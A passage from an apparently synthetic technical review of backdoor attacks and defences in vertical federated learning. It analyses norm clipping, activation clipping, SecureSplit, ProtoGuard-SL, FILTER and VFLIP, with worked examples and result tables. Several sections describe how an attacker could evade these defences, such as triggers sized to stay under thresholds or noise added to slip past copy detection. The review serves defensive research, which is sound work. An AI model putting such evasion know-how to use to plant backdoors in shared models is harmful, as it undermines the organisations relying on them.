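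Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/M).

A change shorter than M stays as it is, and a longer one keeps its direction but has its length cut to M.

The test used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 participants in each round. One of the 30 was an attacker who wanted the model to read certain people's sevens as ones. In most rounds, 90% of honest participants' updates had a norm below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 stopped it only if the server also added a little random noise. The method is still a standard baseline. *SABRE-FL* (2025) includes it, with the threshold set from the median of the participants' updates.

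The server can treat an embedding h in the same ways.

- **Reject:** keep h if ‖h‖ ≤ M and discard it otherwise. This loses everything in an oversized embedding, including an honest one. During training the server can skip the example, but at prediction time it has to refuse an answer or find a substitute.
- **Clip:** replace h with h / max(1, ‖h‖/M). This loses only the amount by which the length exceeded M.
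- **Normalise:** replace h with c·h/‖h‖, so that every embedding has length c. This loses the length of honest embeddings too. If a bottom model gives short embeddings to customers it knows little about, normalisation makes them count as much as the rest.

A size limit will probably help less in vertical learning than in horizontal learning. In horizontal learning with 30 participants, averaging divides an attacker's change by about 30, so a limit of 3 left the attacker able to shift the model by only about 0.1. A vertical server usually joins the embeddings end to end, so the attacker's embedding is not diluted and the attacker doesn't need to enlarge it to compensate. The server also needs a separate threshold for each participant because their embeddings are not comparable.

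The attacker's influence also depends on how much weight the top model gives to its embedding, which a limit on length doesn't control. According to Cho and colleagues, the attacker in VILLAIN also raises its learning rate before poisoning starts, which makes the top model rely more on its embeddings.

### A worked example

Suppose an honest embedding has 64 independent, normally distributed coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its norm is then close to √64 = 8, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7, because coordinates with large and small magnitudes largely offset each other. If a trigger moves 16 of the coordinates by g standard deviations each, some up and some down, the typical norm rises to √(64 + 16g²).

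The server sets its threshold at 9.65, and 99% of honest embeddings fall below it. The table also gives results for the simpler measure that Zhao and colleagues use, an embedding's largest absolute entry, for which the 99% threshold is 3.78.

| Trigger size g | Typical norm | Flagged by norm | Flagged by largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 8.0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 8.9 | 17% | 5% |
| 2 | 11.3 | 97% | 46% |
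| 4 | 17.9 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The norm works better than the largest entry on the middle row because it adds up sixteen moderate shifts, none of which need be extreme. The largest entry works better when the trigger is on a single coordinate. Moving one coordinate by 4 raises the typical norm only to 8.9, but checking the largest entry detects the trigger 59% of the time.

The example overstates how well the detector works. Many coordinates of a real embedding rise and fall together, so the norms of honest embeddings vary more. If their standard deviation were 2 instead of 0.7, the 99% threshold would be about 12.7, and most triggers with g = 2 would go undetected.

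Clipping is less effective than the table might suggest. When the server clips a triggered embedding with g = 4 from norm 17.9 to 9.65, the trigger and the honest content both shrink to 54% of their original size, which leaves the trigger at 2.2 standard deviations. Normalising to length 8 shrinks both a little further. Neither method changes the embedding's direction, so the ratio of trigger to honest content stays the same.

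An attacker can also stay within the limit. It can work out the 99% threshold from its own honest embeddings, then replace an honest embedding with a vector that has 2 or −2 in sixteen positions and 0 elsewhere. This vector has a norm of 8, so the server would not reject it, and neither clipping to 9.65 nor normalising to 8 would change it. Whether such a short trigger still controls the prediction depends on how strongly the top model has learned to respond to it.

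### Why the largest honest embedding is a poor limit

BackSplitVFL limits the norm of its replacement vector to the largest norm among clean embeddings, but Zhao and colleagues found that a threshold at the 99% quantile still detects it easily.

The maximum norm depends on the single most extreme example, and it grows with the number of examples. In the illustration, the largest norm would be around 10.1 among 500 honest embeddings and around 11 among 50,000. A trigger vector of length 11 would therefore pass a limit set at the larger maximum, even though only about one in 50,000 honest embeddings is that long and the attacker sends the vector hundreds of times. One faulty record could raise the maximum further, while the 99% quantile would hardly change.

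The server doesn't know the true class of a new loan application, so it can't compare the embedding only with others of that class. This seems to matter little, because when Zhao and colleagues scored embeddings both against their own class and against all classes together, the two methods gave very similar results on which attacks were detectable, with a correlation of up to 0.98.

Setting the threshold at this quantile causes false alarms, because one honest embedding in a hundred exceeds it by definition. If each of four participants has its own threshold and their errors are independent, about 4% of honest predictions include at least one flagged embedding. With sixteen participants, about 15% do.

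Poisoned embeddings in the reference data can also push the threshold too high. Suppose 5% of a participant's training embeddings carry a trigger, and these are the longest ones. A threshold at the 99% quantile then catches only the longest 1%, which is a fifth of the poisoned embeddings. A lower threshold would catch more, but the server doesn't know how low to set it.

### What happens as the trigger grows

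Two groups varied the size of the trigger and measured how well several defences worked. Cho and colleagues ran VILLAIN on five datasets with triggers from 0.1 to 4.5 standard deviations, spread over three quarters of the attacker's coordinates. In the 64-coordinate illustration, the largest trigger would raise the typical norm from 8.0 to about 32, and their usual trigger of 3 standard deviations would raise it to 22. If real embeddings resembled the illustration, a norm check should have caught the standard attack easily.

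Their own defence, VFLIP, rebuilds embeddings from those of the other participants. It did better on every dataset than the four baselines, which were two kinds of pruning, noise added to the embeddings, and training with clipped and noisy gradients. On CIFAR-10, with the usual trigger size and an attacker who knew the labels, the attack success rate was 3% with VFLIP, 64% with noisy gradients and over 99% with the other three. They credit the rebuilding for VFLIP's success against triggers of size below 2, because it replaces all the embeddings and so can remove a trigger that the detector missed.

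Dou and colleagues tested sizes from 0.5 to 8 on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate stayed below 10% throughout under SecureSplit, their filter for training embeddings, and rose with trigger size under the other defences. Adding noise to the embeddings, for example, left the replacement attack with a success rate of 62% at their default size of 4 and nearly 85% at size 8. This is what one would expect, since noise of a fixed strength hides a small trigger better than a large one. (Their sizes multiply whatever trigger an attack uses, so a 4 here need not mean four standard deviations.)

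Neither group included a norm limit among the baselines. The closest baseline was a trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values in each coordinate. It reduced VILLAIN's success on CIFAR-10 from 76% to 57% at size 4. The experiments suggest that a norm limit would be useful against the large triggers that got past the other baselines, because large triggers are the easiest for it to catch.

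An attacker who knows the defence would choose a size in between. Dou and colleagues simulated such an attacker, using binary search to find the largest trigger their filter accepts. It succeeded 8% of the time on CIFAR-10, only slightly more often than the ordinary attacks. But their filter measures distance in a transformed space. If the server used a plain norm limit instead, the same search would find the limit.

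### Direct tests of size limits

Qiu and colleagues tested normalisation in systems with two participants. Besides scaling, they used an attack that searches for an effective embedding by sending many variants and watching the model's output. On a set of Taiwanese companies labelled bankrupt or solvent, an attacker with 10% of the features succeeded over 99% of the time without normalisation and 30% with it. On MNIST, normalisation cut the success rate of an attacker with 30% of the features from 85% to 0%. But when the attacker held more than half of the features, the attacks worked about as well as they did without normalisation.

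Normalisation probably helps partly by making the attacker's search harder. The attacker estimates the effect of each coordinate by changing it slightly, and Qiu and colleagues expected normalisation to interfere with this. That can't be the whole explanation, because the scaling attack doesn't use this search and its success fell similarly. Zhao and colleagues found the benefit of normalisation much less consistent on data that organisations really hold separately.

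*HASSLE* (He and Chang, 2025) tested a stricter limit against a stronger attack. The attacker replaces its embeddings of target-class examples with a vector that it keeps improving using the gradients the server returns. It also trains its bottom model in advance on its own unlabelled data, which makes its features more influential. The defending server, which has its own features, limits both sources of the attacker's influence after training. It scales the attacker's embeddings to match the norm of its own embeddings and limits the top model's weights on them in the same way.

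The table shows attack success rate and clean accuracy, in per cent, with two parties. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, Imagenette has larger photographs in ten classes, NUS-WIDE consists of features from web images, and Income consists of tabular census data.

| Dataset | Success, no defence | Success, with limit | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
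| CIFAR-10 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 83.2 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.0 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 49.5 |
| Imagenette | 99.3 | 91.7 | 78.9 | 74.6 |
| NUS-WIDE | about 100 | 98.7 | 66.4 | 65.2 |
| Income | 100 | 50.2 | 65.4 (F1) | 62.7 (F1) |

The limit helped most on CIFAR-100 and Income and hardly at all on NUS-WIDE, but the backdoor remained usable on all five datasets. He and Chang suggest that accuracy fell because the task may depend more on the attacker's features than on the server's. If so, no size limit can separate the attacker's legitimate and illegitimate influence.

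A threshold on distance from the average would not have found these embeddings either. He and Chang measured how far each embedding lay from the participant's average, relative to the natural spread in each direction. On Imagenette, the malicious embeddings were closer than the honest ones, with a mean distance of 2.5 against 3.0. On NUS-WIDE they were further away, at 3.6 against 3.0, but that difference was smaller than the standard deviation of the honest distances, which was 1.1.

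This result qualifies the finding by Zhao and colleagues that successful attacks are conspicuous. They tested nine attacks, but not HASSLE. The two groups also used different measures, so HASSLE's embeddings might still have an unusually large entry. Even so, HASSLE is much like the vector of length 8 in the illustration, because its effect comes from a well-chosen direction and depends little on size.

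A different defence limits the gradients that the server sends back, rather than the embeddings. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) reports that clipping gradients by their norm did not stop a backdoor attack that uses no trigger.

### Clipping one activation at a time

Defenses for centrally trained networks usually limit each neuron separately. *MM-BD* (2022) is based on the observation that a backdoor makes some neurons in each layer abnormally active. It gives each neuron j an upper bound zⱼ and replaces its output hⱼ with min(hⱼ, zⱼ). The defender starts with bounds too high to clip anything, then lowers them as far as possible while the network still classifies a small set of clean examples correctly. The defender does not need to know the trigger or the target class. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (2023) develops the method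 and applies it whether or not anyone has detected a backdoor.

Once a neuron reaches its upper bound, a stronger input no longer changes its output. *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (2023) uses this to explain why a trigger may no longer outweigh the genuine features of an image. But the bounds have to be tight. *UNIT* (2024) estimates a narrow normal range for every neuron, since it is hard to tell which ones carry the backdoor, and accepts a small loss of clean accuracy. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) sets both a lower and an upper bound in networks whose neurons communicate in pulses. There too, a narrower range removes more of the backdoor but also clips more clean signals.

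A server could clip the coordinates of an embedding in the same way. In the illustration, 99% of honest values lie between −2.58 and 2.58. Clipping to that range would reduce most of the coordinates carrying a trigger with g = 4 to a magnitude of 2.58 and leave the other 48 intact, whereas clipping the whole vector shrank all 64. The server would need both a lower and an upper limit, because VILLAIN's trigger has both negative and positive entries. Clipping each coordinate would also alter at least one value in 47% of honest embeddings, though usually only slightly. The trigger would keep its pattern of signs, and the top model might still respond to it.

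The server could instead clip the hidden layers of its own top model. Either way, it needs clean examples to set the bounds. *PAD-FT* (2024) notes that a separate clean dataset is usually unavailable even in central training, so it selects a subset of the training data that appears clean. In vertical learning, those examples would again come from the suspected participant.

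## Can poisoned embeddings be filtered out during training?

Even if a server has no embeddings it knows are clean, it can assume that most of those it receives are. It can then compare each training embedding with the others, leave out the ones that don't fit and train the top model on the rest. Zhao and colleagues think defences that act before the model is in use deserve more attention, partly because they save the server work at every later prediction. SecureSplit, FILTER and the newer ProtoGuard-SL all act during training.

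### Rules borrowed from other settings

In horizontal learning, honest participants all train the same model, so their updates should be roughly alike, and the server can treat an update far from the majority as suspect. Embeddings of different customers, however, are supposed to differ. Dou and colleagues adapted two rules from horizontal learning and a general clustering algorithm as baselines for SecureSplit. The table shows attack success rates and clean accuracy, both in per cent, on CIFAR-10 with four participants, one of them an attacker, and a poison rate of 1%. BadVFL is the attack by Naseri and colleagues, and the He attack replaces the whole embedding with a trigger vector.

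| Defence | VILLAIN | Fu | BadVFL | He | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 72 | 47 | 72 | 80–84 |
| Trimmed mean | 57 | 62 | 40 | 60 | 74–83 |
| Multi-Krum | 48 | 65 | 34 | 58 | 64–77 |
| HDBSCAN | 55 | 66 | 44 | 69 | 75–82 |
| SecureSplit | 6 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 83–85 |

The trimmed mean removes only extreme values, so a trigger that stays within the normal range of every coordinate mostly survives.

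Multi-Krum keeps the vectors with the smallest total distance to their neighbours. It discards unusual but clean examples, which probably explains the loss of accuracy. Copies of a trigger vector may pass the filter easily, since they are each other's nearest neighbours. If the rule counts only a few neighbours, the copies look like the most typical embeddings in the batch.

HDBSCAN finds dense groups of points and treats the points between them as noise. In horizontal federated learning, the largest group of updates probably comes from the honest majority. But the clean embeddings in a batch of ten classes may form ten or more groups, and the clustering does not show whether a small extra group is poisoned or contains clean images of an unusual kind of truck.

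### How SecureSplit filters a batch

SecureSplit also relies on a majority, but it changes the distances between embeddings first. In each training round, the server does the following.

1. It combines the participants' embeddings of each example into one vector, as it would for the top model.
2. It reduces each vector to two numbers with UMAP, an algorithm that links every point to its nearest neighbours and then arranges the points on a plane so that linked points stay close.
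3. It expands the two numbers into a long vector again with a polynomial transformation. If the two numbers are u and v, the new entries are terms such as u², uv and v³.
4. It takes the median of each coordinate over all the expanded vectors. Together, these medians form a central point Λ.
5. It finds R, the smallest radius around Λ that contains at least half of the vectors.
6. It widens the radius to (1 + 1/(a + s))R, where s is the variance of the expanded vectors and a is a constant. It trains on the examples inside this radius and drops the others for that round.

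Suppose R is 3 and a is 1. If s = 0.5, the radius grows by a factor of 1 + 1/1.5 = 1.67, and the server accepts vectors up to 5 units from the median. If s = 4, the factor is 1 + 1/5 = 1.2, and the limit is 3.6 units. Dou and colleagues set a to 1.5 by default, so the factor cannot exceed 1.67.

Without the widening, the radius would hold only half the vectors, and the filter would discard nearly half of the clean ones. Dou and colleagues make the widening depend on the variance, s, because poisoned vectors lie far from clean ones, so an attack should raise s and tighten the filter. This effect is weak when few examples are poisoned. In one dimension, a poisoned 1% at distance D from the clean mean adds about 0.0099D² to the variance. To raise s from 0.5 to 4, D would have to be about 19, or 27 times the standard deviation of the clean points, and the filter would exclude a group that far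 away at either value of s. For less extreme triggers, s mostly reflects how much the clean data vary, so the filter will tend to be stricter on a varied dataset whether or not there is an attack.

The factor also depends on the scale of the coordinates. Doubling every coordinate doubles R but quadruples s. In the example with s = 0.5, the factor would fall from 1.67 to 1.33, even though the arrangement of the points would be the same.

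### Which parts of SecureSplit matter

The polynomial step can stretch distances between points. It can't literally restore detail lost in the reduction to two dimensions, as Dou and colleagues describe it, because it computes every new entry from the same two numbers. For example, if three points lie on a line at 1, 2 and 6, the third is five times as far from the first as the second is. Squaring moves them to 1, 4 and 36, which makes the third nearly twelve times as far away. Points far from the origin of the map move the most, whether they are poisoned or clean.

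Dou and colleagues measured the effect by drawing 100 pairs of clean embeddings and 100 mixed pairs, each with one clean and one poisoned embedding, and dividing the average distance in the mixed pairs by the average distance in the clean pairs. For all the attacks they tried, this ratio rose moderately after UMAP and much more after the expansion. But a few very distant points can raise an average, so the ratio alone doesn't show that a filter can separate the two groups.

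The tests of different filters are more informative. The table gives the range of results over five attacks on CIFAR-10, in per cent. (Rows three to five follow the likeliest reading of the paper's list of variants.)

| Vectors | Filter | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nearest half | 45–67 | 78–81 |
| Original | Widened radius | 57–70 | 78–83 |
| Two-dimensional | Nearest half | 42–51 | 76–80 |
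| Two-dimensional | Widened radius | 45–55 | 80–83 |
| Expanded | Nearest half | 1–4 | 79–82 |
| Expanded | k-means | 17–22 | 82–85 |
| Expanded | Widened radius (SecureSplit) | 4–8 | 83–87 |

The expansion makes the largest difference, which is surprising because it adds no information. It may help by changing the shape of the filter. A ball around the median of the expanded vectors corresponds to a curved region of the two-dimensional map, which may exclude poisoned points that a circle would include. Widening the radius then restores three to six percentage points of accuracy but raises attack success by up to four points.

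Filtering the original vectors could make an attack more successful. BadVFL succeeded 47% of the time with no defence and 60 to 62% with either filter. A filter that drops many clean embeddings and few poisoned ones raises the poisoned share of the remaining embeddings. For example, if it removed half of a batch but none of the poisoned embeddings, the poisoned share would rise from 1% to 2%.

The choice of UMAP mattered for only some attacks. When Dou and colleagues instead used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation, VILLAIN's success rate rose from 6% to 25% and the He attack's from 7% to 22%. Spectral signatures have the same weakness, because natural variation can account for those directions. But t-SNE, which preserves neighbourhoods much as UMAP does, was no better than PCA, with success rates of 19% for VILLAIN and 27% for the He attack.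 The other attacks succeeded 2 to 9% of the time whichever reduction method they used. Keeping more than two dimensions weakened the defence against the He attack and made little difference against VILLAIN.

Two other polynomial-like or kernel expansions were only slightly worse, with attack success rates of at most 13%. How the server combined the participants' embeddings also made little difference. Attack success rates were between 3 and 9% whether it joined them end to end, averaged them, or took the largest, smallest or median value in each position.

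The accuracies in these experiments are hard to explain. Dou and colleagues report about 84% on CIFAR-10 without a defence, using four participants with fully connected bottom models, which usually do much worse on photographs than convolutional ones. Hu and colleagues reached only 64 to 71% with four participants and convolutional bottom models, although they did not use rotated or shifted copies of the images, which normally raise accuracy. The comparisons between variants of SecureSplit may still be sound, but another group needs to confirm the absolute figures.

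### Can one median stand for many classes?

The server has the labels during training, but SecureSplit does not use them. It computes one median for all classes, which may not resemble any single class. If ten equal-sized classes form a ring on the map, the median lies in the empty middle. A poisoned group that has moved outwards from its class then falls outside the radius, and the filter removes it. But the filter keeps a group that has moved inwards, because it is closer to the median than any clean embedding.

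The filter can also remove entire clean classes. Suppose the ten classes are compact groups at distances of 1, 2, 3, and so on up to 10 from the median. The nearest half then consists of five whole classes, so R is 5. Even with the widest possible radius, 8.3, the server would drop every example of the two outermost classes.

This doesn't seem to have happened on CIFAR-10. A model trained on only five of ten equal classes could classify at most half of the test images correctly, but accuracy with the nearest-half filter was about 80%, so the filter must have let through examples of nearly every class at some point in training. This may be partly an accidental effect of UMAP. Its layout is partly random and the server computes a new one each round, so the classes on the outside can change.

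Zhao and colleagues found that scores computed with and without labels agreed closely, which gives some support to using one reference for all classes. But the scores partly measure the size of an embedding, and a size that is abnormal for one class is often abnormal for the others. An embedding's position on a map is different, because a position that is normal for a truck may be abnormal for a bird.

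Another problem is that SecureSplit's radius depends on the long distances between separate groups in UMAP's output. UMAP is built to keep neighbours together, and these longer distances are much less reliable. An obvious alternative is to compute a separate median for each class.

### ProtoGuard-SL: a reference for each class

Shui, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoGuard-SL*, take this approach. (One of them, Zhihao Dou, is also the first author of the SecureSplit paper.) For each class c, the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the class's combined embeddings and calls it the prototype p_c. It then describes every embedding E by its cosine similarity to all the prototypes:

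v = [cos(E, p₁), cos(E, p₂), …, cos(E, p_C)],

where C is the number of classes. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. For ten classes, an embedding of several hundred numbers becomes a list of ten similarities. An image of a cat might be very similar to the cat prototype, fairly similar to the dog prototype and not at all similar to the ship prototype.

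For each class c, the server then takes the median of these lists, μ_c, as the normal pattern. The deviation score of an example with label c is its distance from that median, ‖v − μ_c‖.

Comparing an embedding with every class can reveal a trigger that a comparison with its own class would miss. Suppose there are three classes with prototypes along the three axes, and a typical embedding of the first class is (4, 1, 1). Its cosine similarities to the prototypes are 0.94, 0.24 and 0.24. A trigger changes the embedding to (4, −1, 1), with similarities of 0.94, −0.24 and 0.24. The similarity to its own class is unchanged, but the distance between the two lists of similarities is 0.47.

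Cosine similarity ignores the length of the combined vector. But if the participants' embeddings are joined end to end, an attacker who lengthens only its own part also turns the whole vector towards that part, so the method is still somewhat sensitive to size.

To decide which examples to drop, Shui and colleagues rank the n examples of each class by deviation. If an example is the r-th most deviant and there are no ties, its score is

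p = (r + 1)/(n + 1),

and the server keeps it if p is greater than a threshold α, which is 0.5 by default. In a class of 500, the server drops the 249 most deviant examples and keeps 251. It does this in every class and every round, whether or not anyone is attacking.

The paper calls p a conformal p-value, a term from a branch of statistics whose guarantees don't assume a particular distribution. Those guarantees normally require a separate set of clean examples for comparison. Here the server ranks possibly poisoned examples against one another, so p is only a rank and α is the share of each class to remove. When no examples are poisoned, the false positive rate at the default setting is about 50%.

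The results depended heavily on this share. The table shows attack success and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for VILLAIN, the He attack (which Shui and colleagues call the SplitNN attack) and BadVFL, in that order.

| α | Removed from each class | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 68, 69, 46 | 74, 74, 82 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 6, 5, 3 | 83, 85, 84 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 5, 7, 4 | 82, 82, 83 |
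| 0.9 | 90 | 9, 4, 3 | 57, 52, 52 |

The jump between 0.3 and 0.5 is hard to explain if the ranking is good. Shui and colleagues used a poison rate of 5%. If this is 5% of all training examples, an attack on one of ten equal classes poisons half of that class. Removing 30% would then leave a lot of poison, as the first row suggests, but the median is only reliable when most of the class is clean. If the 5% is instead a share of the target class, removing the most deviant 30% should have been more than enough, unless many clean examples deviated more than the poisoned ones.

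A server would also have to choose α without knowing how much of a class is poisoned. Zhao and colleagues argue that a practical defence should not need such tuning, because a server facing an unknown attack cannot measure the attack's success rate to guide the choice. Still, the results suggest choosing a higher α when in doubt, because α = 0.7 lowered accuracy by at most three points compared with α = 0.5.

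Dropping the same kind of example in every round could make the model less accurate on such examples, and average accuracy might not show it. In the loan example, among borrowers who repaid, the half with the most unusual embeddings might include the self-employed or recent immigrants. The bank's model would rarely train on them, although their records are honest.

Shui and colleagues also removed parts of the method, with these attack success rates on CIFAR-10:

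| Version | VILLAIN | He | BadVFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Without the similarity lists | 41 | 48 | 35 |
| Without similarities to other classes | 36 | 34 | 21 |
| Without separate treatment of each class | 23 | 27 | 19 |

The last row is the most direct evidence on whether one reference can work for many classes. Treating the classes together made the attacks about four to six times as successful, though removing the similarity lists helped the attacks more. The result may not hold for SecureSplit, which measures distance in a different space and which Shui and colleagues did not include in their comparisons.

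ProtoGuard-SL's accuracies raise the same doubt as SecureSplit's. With fully connected bottom models on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 83 to 85%, higher than the 77 to 80% measured under attack with no defence, even though the server discards half of its data each round. With ResNet-18 and VGG-19, two standard convolutional networks, accuracy under VILLAIN was 88% and 87%, and attack success was 5% and 4%.

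### How FILTER looks for copies

Hu and colleagues train for 100 epochs and switch on the FILTER defence at epoch 85, after letting the attacker plant its backdoor. The server judges each batch only by its contents, because the attacker can poison different examples in every epoch.

The first part of FILTER, the embedding-based filter, detects near-identical embeddings. In each batch, the server groups embeddings that come from the same participant, have the same label, and lie closer together than a threshold τ, set to 0.001. It then assigns random labels to the embeddings in each participant's largest group.

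Random labels can undo what the top model has already learned about the trigger, whereas deleting the copies would leave it in place. When the same trigger vector appears with the labels "frog", "ship" and "horse", the top model learns that the vector does not predict "aeroplane".

The filter examines each participant's vectors separately, so finding a group of copies also reveals which participant sent them. SecureSplit and ProtoGuard-SL work on the combined vectors instead.

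This part can only catch an attacker that replaces the whole embedding, so it misses VILLAIN. Hu and colleagues also test an attack they call Mask, which overwrites some positions of the embedding with 1 or −1. The unchanged positions keep the embeddings far enough apart to escape detection at a threshold of 0.001.

### How FILTER uses the loss

The second part looks at how easily the top model classifies the embeddings, rather than at the embeddings themselves. The idea comes from centralised training, where *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) compared the training loss on clean and backdoored examples under nine attacks. Under all nine, the loss on backdoored examples fell much faster in the first few epochs, and it fell fastest for the strongest attacks. This happens because a consistent trigger is easier to learn than the varied appearance of a class. The paper's defence uses this difference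 to pick out suspicious examples early in training and then makes the network unlearn them.

In vertical learning, the early epochs may contain no poison. When Hu and colleagues ran *Anti-Backdoor Learning* as a baseline on CIFAR-10, the four attacks still succeeded between 67% and almost 100% of the time. They suggest that Anti-Backdoor Learning had divided the data before the attacker started poisoning. FILTER, which has three stages, therefore uses the low loss that triggered examples have at the end of training.

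At epoch 85, the server creates a second top model with random weights. It trains this model only on the 15% of examples in each batch that have the highest loss under the original model. Triggered examples have a low loss once the backdoor works, so few of them should be included. The new model trains on only about 38 examples from a batch of 256, so it is inaccurate at first, but it is probably free of the backdoor. Meanwhile, the participants still receive gradients from the original model.

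**A growing training set.** From epoch 86, the server compares the two models' losses on each example, L_original and L_new, and computes

score = L_original / |L_original − L_new|.

A poisoned example should get a low score because it is very easy for the original model but not for the new one. The server trains the new model on the highest-scoring examples. The share of examples used grows each epoch by 15% of the share left out, rising from 15% to 28%, then 39%, and finally about 88% at epoch 97.

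Another score, taken from a method for centralized training, uses only the difference between the losses. Hypothetical losses show why the ratio can work better than the difference.

| Example | Original model | New model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 0.01 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 0.005 |
| Typical clean | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Difficult clean | 1.00 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 0.4 |
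| Memorised clean | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The difference makes the difficult clean example look more suspicious than the poisoned one. The ratio puts the difficult example on the clean side, because it is hard for the original model too. The memorised example is a problem for the ratio, because after 85 epochs a network may have memorised many clean training images, and any that the new model hasn't yet learned score almost as low as poison.

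**Unlearning.** From epoch 98, the server trains the new model on the 90% of examples with the highest scores, using their true labels, and on the other 10% using shuffled labels. Shuffling breaks the link between trigger and target class, as in the embedding-based filter. Hu and colleagues used a poison rate of 3%, or about 8 examples per batch, while the lowest 10% contains about 26, so at least 18 of those are clean. They expect shuffling the clean examples' labels to do little harm because the new model was already failing on those examples. After training, the server replaces the original top model with the new one.

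### What each part of FILTER detects

Hu and colleagues tested the parts on CIFAR-10 with two participants. The table shows attack success rates in per cent. Hu and colleagues call the He attack "Optimal Trigger", and BadVFL is the attack by Naseri and colleagues.

| Version | VILLAIN | Mask | He | BadVFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.0 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 72.1 |
| Full FILTER | 10.5 | 17.4 | 0.18 | 28.5 |
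| Without the embedding-based filter | 14.1 | 12.7 | 84.86 | 30.5 |
| Without unlearning | 55.1 | 28.7 | 0.0 | 32.6 |
| Difference instead of ratio | 31.4 | 31.1 | 0.0 | 83.3 |

FILTER's search for copies detects only unusual similarity within a class. Without it, the He attack's success rate rose from 0.18% to 84.86%, while the other three attacks' rates changed by less than five percentage points.

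The changes for the other three attacks are probably noise. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues set τ to zero. No distance is less than zero, so this should turn off the search for copies and give the same results as the third row. They measured 94.9% instead of 84.9% for the He attack and 24.4% instead of 30.5% for BadVFL. So differences of five or even ten points between versions mean little, even though each figure is an average of five runs.

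The loss-based part detects how strongly the top model relies on the trigger, not any of the three traces in the embeddings. That lets it work on VILLAIN and Mask, whose embeddings are not copies. Its unlearning component helped most against VILLAIN, and its ratio component helped most against BadVFL. Without unlearning, VILLAIN still succeeded 55% of the time, so a good deal of poison had evidently reached the new model. It is less clear why the loss-based part fails against the He attack, since a trigger that controls 94% of predictions should produce a low loss. Hu and colleagues offer no explanation.

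An attack success rate of 0.18% is lower than the roughly 3% expected from a model with 69% accuracy that ignored the trigger. The new model seems to have learned to avoid the target class when the trigger is present. This stops the attack, but the model may then misclassify triggered examples that truly belong to the target class.

An attacker could easily avoid the search for copies at the default threshold by adding just enough noise to push its copies more than 0.001 apart, even if they still varied less than honest embeddings. In an embedding with 64 coordinates, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 in each would be enough. Hu and colleagues added noise to the trigger on CIFAR-10, but the filter still caught it, so that noise was presumably smaller.

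A larger threshold would make evasion harder. With τ = 0.1, a hundred times the default, the He attack still failed, and clean accuracy fell by 0.4 to 6 points depending on the attack. But BadVFL's success rate rose from 23% to 52%, for no obvious reason.

The share of high-loss examples in the first stage involves a similar trade-off. Lowering it from 15% to 10% reduced Mask's success rate from 17% to 6%, but also reduced clean accuracy by about three points. Raising it from 15% to 20% increased BadVFL's success rate from 23% to 35%, as one would expect if more poisoned examples reached the new model while it was still learning.

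The loss-based part also has trouble with weak backdoors. It assumes that triggered examples have unusually low loss under the original model, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold when the attack's success rate is lower than the model's accuracy on clean examples. BadVFL was the weakest of the four attacks on CIFAR-10 without a defence, and it survived FILTER best.

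## Can a triggered embedding be caught or repaired when the model is in use?

A backdoor that survives training still needs a trigger to activate it when the model is in use, so the server can examine each embedding before passing it to the top model. For a new customer, the server has the other participants' embeddings but no label.

Cho and colleagues built VFLIP on that comparison. During training, the trigger accompanied only target-class embeddings, but at inference it appears beside embeddings of other classes. A network that has learned which embeddings occur together should therefore predict an embedding quite different from the one the attacker sends.

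### How VFLIP learns which embeddings belong together

The network is a masked autoencoder, which learns to rebuild hidden parts of its input from the parts that remain. In VFLIP, each hidden part is a participant's whole embedding.

After the joint model finishes training, the server takes the embeddings from the last epoch, including any poisoned ones, and rescales each coordinate to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then trains the autoencoder on two tasks in turn.

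- **All but one:** hide the embedding of one random participant and predict it from all the others.
- **One to one:** pick two participants at random, hide everything except the embedding of one, and predict the embedding of the other.

The loss is the distance between the predicted embedding and the true one. The server also blanks out about 10% of the input at random, so that the network doesn't rely on a few coordinates. The one-to-one task supplies the predictions used to detect a trigger, and the all-but-one task is close to what the network does when it repairs a triggered embedding. Cho and colleagues found that training on both tasks gave steadier results than training on either alone.

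For a new query, the server shows the autoencoder only participant *j*'s embedding and reads off its prediction ĥ_{j→i} for participant *i*. The anomaly score is the distance between that prediction and the embedding that participant *i* sent:

s_{j→i} = ‖ĥ_{j→i} − hᵢ‖.

The server does this for every ordered pair, which makes 12 scores with four participants and 56 with eight. A score is suspicious if it exceeds the threshold

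tᵢ = μᵢ + ρσᵢ,

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of all of participant *i*'s scores on the training embeddings. Cho and colleagues set ρ to 2, or to 2.5 for Imagenette. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them would exceed a threshold with ρ = 2. For any distribution, at most a fifth would.

The score works like the earlier size check, but it measures distance from a prediction instead of from zero. In the illustration with 64 independent coordinates, the trigger moves 16 of them by one standard deviation. A check on the plain norm, with its threshold two standard deviations above the mean, would flag about 27% of these triggered embeddings. If another participant's embedding predicts half of the variance in each coordinate, the natural spread shrinks but the trigger's shift doesn't, and the same rule flags about two thirds. If it predicts 90%, the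 rule flags practically all of them, and if it predicts nothing, the score is no better than the size check. VFLIP's advantage therefore depends on how closely the participants' features are related, and neighbouring strips of one photograph are probably more closely related than a bank's and an insurer's records.

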